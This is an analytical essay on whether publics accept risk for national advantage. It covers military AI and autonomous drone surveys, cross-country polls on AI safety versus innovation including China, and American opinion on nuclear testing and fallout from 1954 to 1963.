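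Only the 7% is a published percentage. The rest are estimates from the published odds ratios, which compare each group with the one above it. A 7% share means odds of 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. The odds ratio for equal risk was 2.011, which gives odds of 0.151 and a share of 13%. The next ratio, 10.24, raises the share to about 61%. The last ratio, 1.241, was too small to rule out chance.

Only 7% chose the autonomous drone when the risk was unstated, but a majority chose it when it was modestly more accurate. The 7% is also far below the 39% who supported development in Gallup's survey. One reason may be that Gallup's respondents could not choose a human-piloted weapon instead.

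None of the groups read that the autonomous drone made more mistakes, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a known high error rate reduces support. Only 7% were in favor to begin with, so support couldn't have fallen much. But people seem to assume a high error rate when they aren't given one. Another 300 Americans estimated the risks in the same story, and on average they put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was relatively safe were more likely to choose it.

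This complicates Carpenter's account of conscience. In the 28-country poll, about two-thirds of opponents said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line". Yet many Americans in the drone experiment readily chose the autonomous drone when it would spare civilians, which is itself a moral reason. In a follow-up survey a month later, people who cared more about human dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but on balance even they seemed willing to set that concern aside for a modest gain in accuracy. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

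About a third still chose the human-piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may not have believed the figures. Others apparently think a human should make the decision even if more innocent people die. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, found a similar mixture in an American conjoint experiment on types of weapon. Expected civilian casualties had the strongest influence on support for a strike, but the type of weapon also had a large influence.

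A terrorist enemy might have made people unusually willing to approve the strike. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in *Mind over Metal* with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, as well as the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's February 2026 announcement of the results, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect and that people responded similarly to the risk information in all four countries.

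There is therefore no sign that facing a hostile state makes people more forgiving of a weapon's mistakes, but the announcement gives no effect sizes, so a small effect remains possible. An aggressive state also may not have autonomous weapons, and it was the rival's head start that changed answers in Gallup's survey. To find out whether a head start makes people accept a higher error rate, researchers would have to vary both. They could tell half of the participants that the enemy already uses autonomous drones, and in both halves vary the error rate of American drones from well below a human pilot's to well above it. If rivalry makes people tolerate mistakes, then as the error rate rises, support should fall more slowly among those told about the enemy's drones.

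### Why people who fear AI may support its military use

One result seems to suggest that danger makes military AI more attractive. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's benefits and risks to society. The researchers had predicted that people who saw greater risks would be less supportive of the military uses, but they were slightly more supportive.

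The effect of perceived risk is small. On scales from 1 to 7, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be about 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. The same comparison for perceived benefits gives 2.7 points. Hawkish views about military force also mattered more than perceived risk.

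Participants judged whether AI would destroy jobs, take away people's control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters and threaten humanity's existence. These risks did not include a weapon going wrong. A person who worries mostly about unemployment can support military AI without accepting any risk of an accident.

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is a security dilemma, in which each country arms to protect itself and so makes the others feel less safe. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may expect other countries to use it in war and conclude that their own armed forces need it too. The second is that people who rate the risks highly may simply think AI is important. They see both great promise and great danger in it, perhaps because they know more about it, and want their armed forces to have it.

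The survey's other findings only partly support the first explanation. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were a little more supportive of military AI, which is consistent with a security dilemma. But trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including in the United States, where politicians often mention China. And people with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were more supportive of military AI, although they presumably see less need for their country to arm itself.

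Some people may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would make them appear worried about AI, confident in international rules and supportive of military AI all at once. Jungherr and colleagues say that a single survey of this kind cannot distinguish between their explanations. An experiment could do so by telling a random half of the participants that an adversary is using military AI, then checking whether perceived risk predicts support more strongly in that half.

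Even in this survey, people were warier when a machine could kill by itself. The fully autonomous defense system had the lowest average rating in every country. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were clearly less supportive of that system, though their objection made almost no difference to their views on the six uses as a whole.

### A wrong target and a catastrophe at home

Participants' acceptance of a drone that sometimes hits the wrong target does not mean they would accept a catastrophe that could reach American cities. In the Nigeria scenario, the villagers bore the danger and the UN troops were safe. Some participants may have cared less about foreign civilians than they would about their neighbors, while others may have chosen the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

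Participants in the drone experiment also had a human pilot to compare the machine with, and figures from earlier operations. If one drone misidentifies its target in 5% of strikes and another in 10%, a thousand strikes with each will produce about 50 and 100 mistakes, an obvious difference. Catastrophes don't leave that kind of record. A military AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. A system ten times as dangerous would still have a 90% chance. After ten years without a nuclear war, the armed forces could not tell from experience which of the two they had, and the kind of information that changed so many minds in the experiment would not exist.

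If China has autonomous drones, American drones may help fight them off or deter an attack. But an American AI system that escapes human control gives no protection against a Chinese one that also escapes, and having both adds to the danger.

Ordinary errors can also harm a country's own forces. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite several incidents in which the Patriot missile defense system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Commanders can respond to such an accident by changing the software or switching the system off, but they may not be able to do so after a nuclear exchange. GovAI's war-risk article described accidents involving nuclear weapons, and reading it slightly reduced support for investing in military AI.

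## Do people in China and other countries answer differently?

Most people in these surveys live in the United States. Only the United States and China have a realistic chance of winning an AI race, so people in China may have similar reasons to accept risk for a lead. Almost everyone else would share the danger of a catastrophe without their country gaining the lead.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

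The best comparison is a conjoint experiment from December 2025, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI.

Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Participants chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

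The main results are marginal means. A marginal mean is the share of proposals with a certain feature that people chose, whatever the other features were. People always chose between two proposals, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. People chose about 56% of safety proposals and about 44% of innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was 12 points in both the workplace and policing, and 14 in warfare. People also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

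The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs, half of the safety proposals (or half of the innovation proposals) had to lose. If *p* is the share of people who chose safety in the other 57% of pairs, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56%, and therefore *p* is about 61%.

The table gives the same calculation for each country, from the published effects.

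| Country | Gap between safety and innovation, in percentage points | Chose safety when the purposes differed | Preferred authority | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 69% | Government | International |
| Germany | 21 | 68% | Government | International |
| United States | 17 | 65% | Government | No clear preference |
| South Africa | 14 | 62% | No clear preference | International |
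| Brazil | 9 | 58% | Companies, slightly | International |
| India | 3 | 53% | No clear preference | International |
| China | 1 | 51% | Government | National |

The American figure of 65% is well below the 80% who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's poll. Participants in the experiment had two other features to consider, and some weren't concentrating. Among the Americans, 44% failed a fairly demanding attention check, and careless answers pull every share toward 50%. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed the check, the preferences became slightly stronger.

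A more important limit for the question of national advantage is that none of the proposals named a rival or put a lead at stake. Both options were also forms of regulation, so choosing innovation did not mean asking for fewer rules, let alone a race. The introduction to the warfare questions did mention "advantages on the battlefield" and concerns about arms races, and respondents still preferred safety, but they never read that their own country would fall behind. The other two introductions described harms such as job losses and privacy violations, so "safety" did not necessarily mean protection from catastrophic risk.

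### Why the Chinese result stands out

In China the preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). A small sample doesn't explain this, because the margin of error on the Chinese gap is only about 1.4 points, so the true gap is unlikely to be more than 3 points. Inattention doesn't explain it either, since 69% of Chinese participants passed the attention check, more than in any other country except South Africa.

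India's result also falls just short of significance, but it is much less certain. More than half of the Indian participants failed the check, and the researchers counted some of the few less educated participants up to 17 times to make the sample resemble the population. The real Indian preference could be zero or about 6 points.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth. Another likely reason is that Chinese participants were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity rather than a risk. Across the seven countries, people who saw more risk in AI chose safety more often. Choosing innovation doesn't show that someone is willing to accept a danger if they think AI is harmless.

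Chinese participants agreed more strongly than those in the other six countries that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this may be a habit of giving high ratings, since they also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. They preferred government rules to company rules by 10 points, the largest such gap in the experiment. They seem to want the state in charge of AI but not to mind much whether it puts safety or innovation first.

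In the same experiment, "elite" participants, meaning those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, favored safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these characteristics. If the people who run governments and companies resemble this group, their policies might carry more risk than the public wants.

However, this comparison pools all seven countries, and the samples from China and India contained far more people with high incomes (35% and 48%) than the American one (13%). Elite participants favored government rules more strongly than others did, and so did Chinese participants. Part of the gap between elites and the public may therefore be a gap between countries. The analysis was also not planned in advance, and well-paid managers are imperfect stand-ins for government ministers.

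### Chinese students and a worldwide pause

Few surveys have asked people in China about the more extreme risks. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two leading universities, in April 2024. Many of these students will go on to influential jobs, but their views don't show what the public thinks.

Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI that does not share human goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked a similar question the year before.

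The two countries differed more over a pause. Of the students, 35% favored halting the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43% were against it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults supported such a pause and 25% opposed it, and YouGov found even more support. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, polled Chinese people in 2023 and got a result closer to the students', with 27% supporting a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But 91% of its participants wanted a compulsory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services.

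A worldwide pause would have kept China in second place for six months, but it would also have stopped the United States from pulling further ahead, so a student who trusted everyone to obey it had no reason to fear losing ground. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but most students probably thought a pause was unnecessary, since so few saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Their answers about the United States were more cooperative than talk of an AI race would suggest. About 61% disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the preference for national rules in the seven-country experiment, unless people distinguish between an agreement with the United States and rules that many countries write together.

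More recent figures on the general public mostly measure optimism. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2026, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The Chinese share had risen by 9 points since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so optimism there grew despite several years of public warnings about AI.

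Asterisk adds that optimism and fear can look the same among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A clerk who hurries to learn AI because he expects to lose his job otherwise may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial.

No published survey appears to have asked the Chinese public to choose between AI safety and a lead over the United States. The closest evidence is the experiment in which reminders of American competition made Chinese internet users more willing to share personal data. It suggests that appeals to rivalry can sway people in China too, at least when they are asked to give up some privacy.

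### Do Chinese respondents say what they think?

People who live under censorship may give a pollster the answer they think the authorities want. Corvino and Li promised the students anonymity but also collected their WeChat IDs to pay them, and cautious students might not have believed the promise. The two most political questions were about regulation by the Chinese government, which 85% supported, and cooperation with the United States. Both results match the government's position.

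That doesn't make them false. Polls in the United States, where people can criticize the government freely, have also found large majorities in favor of regulating AI. The students were also willing to name a worry that is awkward for their government, which has installed cameras throughout its cities. When they ranked the risks of AI, more of them put surveillance or loss of privacy first (27%) than any other risk.

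The conjoint experiment hides people's opinions somewhat better, because each choice involves three features and nobody can tell from a single answer which one decided it. Chinese participants also didn't simply repeat official policy. They preferred national rules to international ones, even though President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. On safety and innovation, they had no obvious official answer to repeat, since the government promotes both.

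Candor is probably a bigger problem for the optimism figures. The Communist Party treats AI as critical to the country's modernization, so calling it a threat to humanity may be riskier than praising it. If some people hide their fears, the true Chinese preference for safety is stronger than the experiment found, though existing surveys can't show by how much.

### What Britons and Europeans would give up

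European leaders have also warned about falling behind. According to YouGov's *European political monthly*, national and EU leaders at a summit in Paris in February 2025 called for less regulation and more investment to keep up with other countries, but their voters had other priorities.

Later that year, for *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, English, Posthofen and colleagues asked people in a range of Western countries to choose between effective regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and letting new technology develop freely with less regulation. Britons chose regulation by 78% to 8%, Australians by 76% to 10%, Americans by 71% to 14% and Germans by 59% to 19%. Even in Spain, where people feel more positive about AI than almost anywhere else in the survey, 73% chose regulation. In the European Commission's early 2026 survey of EU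 citizens, 80% thought AI development should be carefully regulated for safety even if this constrained developers.

Like the Gallup question in the United States, these questions mention slower development but not the country's position. Two British polls did mention it. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 38% of 1,928 adults polled in late 2025 thought it mattered to keep pace with other countries, "even if this means lighter rules". *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (ITIF, 2024) reports a 2024 poll in which 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier, while 43% wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed.

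Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on AI, while ITIF usually warns against heavy regulation. Yet their polls found almost the same share of Britons willing to favor speed or lighter rules for the sake of the country's position. That share is nearly five times the 8% who chose free development in YouGov's poll. The questions differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but as in the United States, caution seems less popular when it means falling behind than when it only means delay.

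However, 89% of respondents in the same poll agreed that companies should not release AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". At least 27% of all respondents, and therefore most of the 38%, must have agreed with both statements. Parker's poll did not ask them to choose between the two.

Fear of extinction does little to explain these majorities. In the summer of 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. On average, 61% picked nuclear war, 14% picked the death of the bees, and 13% picked robots or AI.

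### Who do people think is ahead?

What people would give up by slowing down depends partly on who they think is winning. The London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, published by The Next Web, reports that a clear majority in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. "Majority" may be too strong, because *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, published by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, gives the share as "at least 40%" in Canada, Britain and France. China could still be the most common answer there.

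According to Futurism, 51% of Americans thought the US led in AI, 24% chose China and 25% didn't know. But in Pew's June 2026 survey, only 12% of Americans put the US ahead. Pew let people answer that the two countries were equal, but only 18% did, so that option can't explain the whole 39-point difference. Perhaps people judge "capability and innovation" differently from "developing AI", or perhaps many have no firm idea who is ahead and their answers depend on how the question is worded.

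People who think China leads also do not necessarily want it to. People in Public First's survey trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, while opinion on Chinese models was split between strong trust and strong distrust. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of these respondents named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalries.

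### Countries that would share the danger without the lead

A Brazilian or a South African has little to gain from a race between America and China. In the formula for when racing is worth it, the added probability of leading is zero for a country that can't lead, so any added risk is a pure loss. The exception is someone who cares which of the others wins, such as a Briton who fears a Chinese lead and might accept some danger to help America stay ahead, though perhaps not much. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted either the United States or China.

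If people reasoned this way, those in countries with no chance of leading should choose safety most often. Britons and Germans do choose it more often than Americans, but South Africans choose it a little less often than Americans, and Brazilians less often still. Indians choose safety hardly more often than they choose innovation. How promising AI looks to people seems to matter more than their country's place in the race. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), a survey of 6,961 people in six countries, found that protecting innovation mattered more to people in Japan, South Africa and the United States than to people in the other three. That split does not separate leaders from followers either. In all six countries, people rejected the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions.

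A country's place in the race fits the answers on international rules much better. In the seven-country experiment, the five countries that are unlikely to lead all preferred international rules, by 3 to 7 points. Of the two that could lead, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules by 4 points. This makes sense as self-interest, since Brazilian law can't prevent an accident in a Californian laboratory, but an international rule might. Americans and Chinese can restrain the most important developers through their own governments, and international rules would give other countries a say over their lead. However, the differences are small, and with only seven countries there could be other explanations.

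Many of these countries are more likely to lose American goodwill through strict rules than a place at the front of AI development. YouGov also asked about this risk, but for large technology companies in general rather than AI. Britons wanted to enforce regulations on these companies, even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, by 75% to 9%, and Germans by 64% to 11%. Trump is unpopular in both countries, so respondents may not have minded annoying him. Romanians, who share a border with Ukraine and may worry more about losing American support, favored enforcement by a narrower 43% to 29%.

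## Did Americans accept nuclear fallout to stay ahead of the Soviet Union?

Pollsters in the 1950s could ask Americans about an existing danger, the fallout from nuclear tests, whereas pollsters who ask about AI have to describe a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Most Americans wanted their country to keep testing while the Soviet Union was free to do so, and most would have supported stopping if both countries did. It is less clear that they knowingly accepted the danger, because their government told them it was slight.

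### Fallout and Castle Bravo

A nuclear weapon that explodes in the open produces radioactive particles, which the wind carries until they come down as fallout. The heaviest fallout lands within hours, near the test site and downwind of it, while the finest dust can travel around the world. Scientists worried especially about strontium-90, which the body stores in bone as if it were calcium. Boyer (1984) writes in *From Activism to Apathy* that it began to show up in wheat and milk in 1959. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* reports 528 atmospheric tests worldwide, 215 of them American.

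The earliest nuclear tests caused little controversy in the United States. That changed in March 1954 with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its fallout reached 236 Marshallese on nearby atolls, 31 American weather personnel and the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. One of the fishermen died. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. President Eisenhower's administration briefly considered one, but it wanted to keep America's technical lead and saw no way to enforce a ban.

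### What Americans told the pollsters

Most of the figures below come from *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a dissertation that collected the American polls on nuclear testing. One comes from Boyer, who cites the political scientist Eugene Rosi's 1965 article *Mass and Attentive Opinion on Nuclear Weapons Tests and Fallout, 1954–1963*. The July 1963 figures come from *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963), published a week before test-ban talks opened in Moscow. Louis Harris was also President Kennedy's pollster.

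Where the table gives a range or a description, it uses Graham's categories, in which support of 60% to 69%, for example, is a "consensus". Quotation marks show the original wording.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup, national | "Call off the rest of the tests" of the hydrogen bomb, or "go ahead with them"? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | NORC, national | Should the United States "continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now"? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
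| March 1955 | NORC, those who chose "continue" | Should all countries, including Russia, "sign an agreement to stop any further H-bomb tests"? | 62% good idea |
| Early 1956 | NORC, national | Same first question as in March 1955 | 83% continue |
| April 1957 | Gallup, national | Is there "real danger from 'fallout'" from the tests now being done? | 52% yes |
| April 1957 | Gallup, national | If all other nations, "including Russia, agreed to stop", should the United States agree? | 60–69% yes |
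| April 1958 | Gallup, national | Without a halt, is fallout likely to be "a threat to the health of future generations"? | More yes than no, but under half |
| May 1958 | Minnesota Poll | After Russia's proposal for a general halt, should the government "make the tests, or cancel them"? | 62% make them, 24% cancel |
| November 1959 | Gallup, national | "Would you like to have this agreement continued next year, or not?" (the pause in testing) | 77% yes, according to Boyer |
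| March 1960 | Minnesota Poll | "A good idea or a poor idea" to start testing again this year? | 28% good, 51% poor |
| June 1961 | Gallup, national | With no permanent agreement, should the United States "resume tests at this time, or not"? | At least half say resume |
| September 1961 | Minnesota Poll | The United States has resumed testing soon after Russia. "Do you approve or disapprove of our action?" | 89% approve |
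| November 1961 | Gallup, national | Should the United States "start tests in the atmosphere"? | More no than yes, neither a majority |
| November 1961 | Gallup, national | Is there enough fallout "right now to be a danger to people, or not"? | 61% no |
| March 1962 | Gallup, national | Should the United States "resume tests in the atmosphere"? | 60–69% yes |
| July 1963 | Harris, national | Attitude to a test-ban agreement with the Russians | 73% favor, 17% oppose |
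| August 1963 | Gallup, the 77% who had heard of the treaty | Should the Senate "vote approval of this ban, or not"? | 63% yes, 17% no |

### Stopping alone and stopping together

NORC's two questions from March 1955 show how much depended on the Soviet Union. Fifteen percent of adults wanted the United States to stop testing at once. Another 80% wanted it to continue, but 62% of these people thought an agreement to stop everyone's tests would be a good idea, and

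0.80 × 62% = about 50% of all adults.

Half of Americans conditionally supported ending the tests. If the first 15% would also have welcomed an agreement, as Graham reasonably assumes, about 65% favored stopping if both countries did. Only 27% wanted to keep testing even with an agreement.

NORC asked the second question only of people who had just chosen to continue testing, and some of them may have said yes to seem less warlike. But in April 1957 Gallup asked all its respondents about a general halt, without asking the first question beforehand, and at least 60% were in favor.

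A Soviet proposal alone did not change many minds. In the spring of 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to stop nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had just completed a long series of tests, and the United States was about to begin its own. Minnesotans preferred to go ahead with the American tests by 62% to 24%, and some pointed out that the Soviets had already finished theirs.

Both countries stopped testing in November 1958. A year later 77% of Americans wanted the pause to continue, and in March 1960 about half of Minnesotans thought it would be a poor idea to resume testing. These results count against Graham's claim that the public gave the moratorium little support. Graham groups the moratorium with unilateral restraint because no treaty bound the Soviet Union. But Gallup called it an agreement between the two countries, and many respondents probably saw it that way as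 long as both were keeping it.

By June 1961 at least half of Americans wanted to resume nuclear testing even though the Soviet Union had not yet done so, which means reciprocity doesn't explain every answer. Gallup had just reminded respondents that talks since 1958 had produced no permanent agreement. They may have lost patience or suspected that the Soviets were cheating.

In July 1957, 80% of Minnesotans thought they could not count on the Soviet Union to live up to a test ban. People who expected cheating could still have reason to want a ban, because a large explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide and the United States could resume testing if it detected one, which would limit the harm. Harris found that more than a third of those who favored a ban attached conditions, mostly that the Soviet Union keep its word or allow inspections.

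### Accepting fallout to keep up

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961. Kennedy ordered American tests four days later, and 89% of Minnesotans approved. Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, specified that the tests would take place "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout." The approval therefore does not show that Minnesotans accepted fallout to keep up with the Soviet Union.

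Gallup's questions about atmospheric tests are therefore a better measure. In November 1961, after the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about fifty megatons, more Americans still opposed U.S. atmospheric tests than favored them. By March 1962, at least 60% were in favor. In Iowa, where pollsters asked the same question twice, support rose from 55% in November to 61% in April, while opposition fell from 32% to 23%. Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing that spring.

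The biggest Soviet explosions came before the first of these polls, so they can't by themselves explain the shift that followed. Arguments at home may have contributed. The weapons laboratories and the armed forces were pressing for atmospheric tests, and Time's *The Atom* argued that America's security mattered more than the foreign criticism testing would attract. Some people may also have needed a few months to conclude that the moratorium was over for good.

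In July 1963 Harris asked people how they now felt about Kennedy's decision to resume nuclear testing, and why. Of all respondents, 82% approved, including 45% whose reason was to stay ahead of Russia. Another 13% saw no other choice, and 12% wanted to be ready for anything. Only 4% said they opposed the decision because tests endangered health.

These answers are the clearest evidence that many Americans supported testing for national advantage. They are weaker evidence that people accepted fallout, because the 1961 decision was for underground tests. Some who wanted to stay ahead may also have seen the lead mainly as protection against nuclear attack.

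### Why opinion changed

The share of Americans who could correctly explain the word "fallout" rose from 17% in March 1955 to 56% in November 1961, the largest increase in public knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear or arms control issue. Yet few turned against testing because of fallout. In Minnesota in May 1958, 44% of those who wanted to cancel the tests mentioned fallout or harm to health, which comes to about 11% of all adults. The Iowa poll of November 1961 gives almost the same figure.

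Graham concludes that concern about fallout played only a limited part in public opinion. This may be slightly too strong, because people often give a pollster only one of their reasons. In Harris's survey, 10% of the public approved of a test ban because it would reduce fallout, and 16% because they wanted to find a way to end the tests. Some of the 16% presumably wanted to end the tests because of fallout.

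The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which began in 1957, ran the best-known campaign against testing. One of its advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a little girl, and in May 1960 thousands of people attended its rally in New York's Madison Square Garden. Boyer thinks the campaign "unquestionably" increased opposition to testing, but about 65% of Americans had already favored an agreement two years before SANE existed. The campaign may have convinced people that fallout was harmful, kept the issue in the news and pressured politicians, without persuading most of the public that America should stop alone.

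Presidents seem to have influenced people who followed an issue closely more than the rest of the public. Rosi distinguished these attentive citizens from the mass public. Graham estimates that they made up 25% to 40% of the public, depending on the issue, and identifies them by their interest, education, class and occupation. Attentive citizens supported testing more than other Americans did and, in 1955 and 1956, were less supportive of an agreement to stop it. After Eisenhower began speaking in favor of an agreement in 1957, they became more supportive of one than the general public. He had apparently changed their minds, while the rest of the public had supported an agreement before he did.

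Party loyalty affected opinion on nuclear testing when the candidates disagreed about it. In the 1956 election campaign, Eisenhower's Democratic opponent, Adlai Stevenson, proposed stopping large hydrogen bomb tests. Democrats and Republicans usually differed little on testing, but they were sharply divided during the campaign and for about six months afterwards. According to Time's *The Campaign*, ten scientists at the California Institute of Technology publicly backed Stevenson, and the institute's president rebuked them for taking a "partisan stand."

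Graham blames Stevenson for presenting his proposal to stop nuclear tests as something the United States should do alone, an idea most voters rejected. But NORC described it to respondents as an offer to stop "assuming Russia and England will do the same," so voters may have been reacting to two different versions of the proposal.

Soviet behavior made the most visible difference to public opinion on nuclear testing. Over three-quarters of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium while the Soviet Union was observing it, but within seven months of the moratorium's collapse, most wanted atmospheric tests. Graham finds little sign that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed what people wanted, although it pushed the two governments toward a treaty.

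Rosi concluded that public opinion on testing was volatile. Graham argues that it was fairly stable once the questions about American testing are separated from those about an agreement. Both descriptions can be true of the same people, because someone who always wants the United States to do what the Soviet Union does will give opposite answers in 1959 and 1961 without changing his mind.

### Did people know what they were accepting?

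In the spring of 1955 four in five Americans wanted to continue the hydrogen bomb tests, but fewer than one in five could say what fallout was. Most of the tests' supporters therefore can't have weighed the danger of fallout against the military benefit. Earl Ubell, science editor of the New York Herald Tribune, said in a program preserved by the broadcaster WGBH that the public didn't know enough about fallout "to make intelligent decisions." He said neither the press nor scientists had explained it well.

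Ignorance is only part of the explanation, though. Attentive citizens, who presumably knew more, were especially unreceptive to the argument that fallout was a serious problem. But people who followed the news closely also heard more of the government's reassurances. In February 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had told Americans that the tests posed little hazard to health.

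*Facts Associated with the Continuance of the Nuclear Weapons Testing Program*, an official paper from September 1957, proposed comparing the possible damage to people with the diplomatic and military reasons for testing. It put the yearly dose from strontium-90 in children's bones at 1 unit, against 130 to 500 units from radium and other sources. If testing continued indefinitely at the same rate, the strontium dose would rise to between 3 and 30 units, which is between 0.6% (3 / 500) and 23% (30 / 130) of the dose from other sources.

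Leading scientists disagreed even more widely. Time reported an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling that a single fifty-megaton bomb would cause 40,000 babies to be born with physical defects over the next few generations, and 400,000 more defective births or stillbirths over 6,000 years. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, called such fears grossly exaggerated. In a book with Albert Latter, he compared the danger of worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight. Fallout was therefore a catastrophe by Pauling's estimate but carried very little risk by Teller's.

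The philosopher Sidney Hook defended testing on different grounds. He called its effects "part of the tragic costs of freedom," openly arguing for accepting harm in exchange for an advantage over a rival. The White House's *Statement by the President* offered a third defense, that the critical issue was preventing nuclear war rather than testing. If tests helped deter a war, they could make Americans safer even if fallout did some harm. In 2026, Trump combined similar claims about AI, saying that the danger was exaggerated and that winning would help to control it.

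Polls suggest that Teller's argument was at least as influential as Hook's, although Arms Control Wonk writes that Hook's won the debate. In November 1961, 61% of Americans saw no present danger from fallout, so they did not think they were making a tragic sacrifice.

Some Americans saw a danger in fallout and still wanted to continue testing. In Gallup's April 1957 poll, 52% thought fallout was a real danger, and Graham calculates that 29% both thought so and wanted the United States to join a general halt to testing. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, about 23% saw a danger but did not say the United States should stop testing if all other nations did. Some of that 23% had no opinion on a halt. The rest come closest to having knowingly accepted fallout, though Gallup had not told them how many people it might harm.

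### People with little say

Fallout doses also varied widely around the average and were highest near the test sites and downwind of them. The resulting cancers would take years to document, and Arms Control Wonk points out that supporters of testing could play down the harm in the meantime. The Marshallese could not vote in American elections, and national polls of Americans did not include them. Much of the danger that some Americans accepted therefore fell on people whom nobody had asked.

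People downwind of the Nevada test site could vote, but they were a small minority. Graham found stronger support for testing in the Rocky Mountain states than elsewhere in the country, but this is weak evidence that those closest to the tests accepted the risk. Most people in the region lived far from the worst fallout. Those who lived close to it had heard the same official reassurances as everyone else, and a national poll would have reached very few of them.

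Britain tested its own weapons but could not hope to lead the arms race. After Castle Bravo, more than a hundred Labour members of Parliament signed petitions against testing, but the British government opposed Eisenhower's decision to propose a moratorium in 1958 because it wanted to preserve its own right to test. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, 16% of people in Britain thought American actions were considerably to blame, compared with 5% in three large American cities and 26% in New Delhi. Britons were thus somewhat more likely than Americans to think both sides were driving the race.

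### What the treaty left alone

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). In Iowa the following month, 69% favored the treaty and 13% opposed it.

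The treaty allowed underground testing to continue. Kennedy had wanted a complete ban, but the two governments could not agree on inspections, and a private count of senators suggested that such a treaty would fall about ten votes short. Graham thinks Kennedy might have pushed harder for a complete ban if he had known how popular a mutual ban was. To win the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support for the partial ban, the administration promised more testing and said it would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests.

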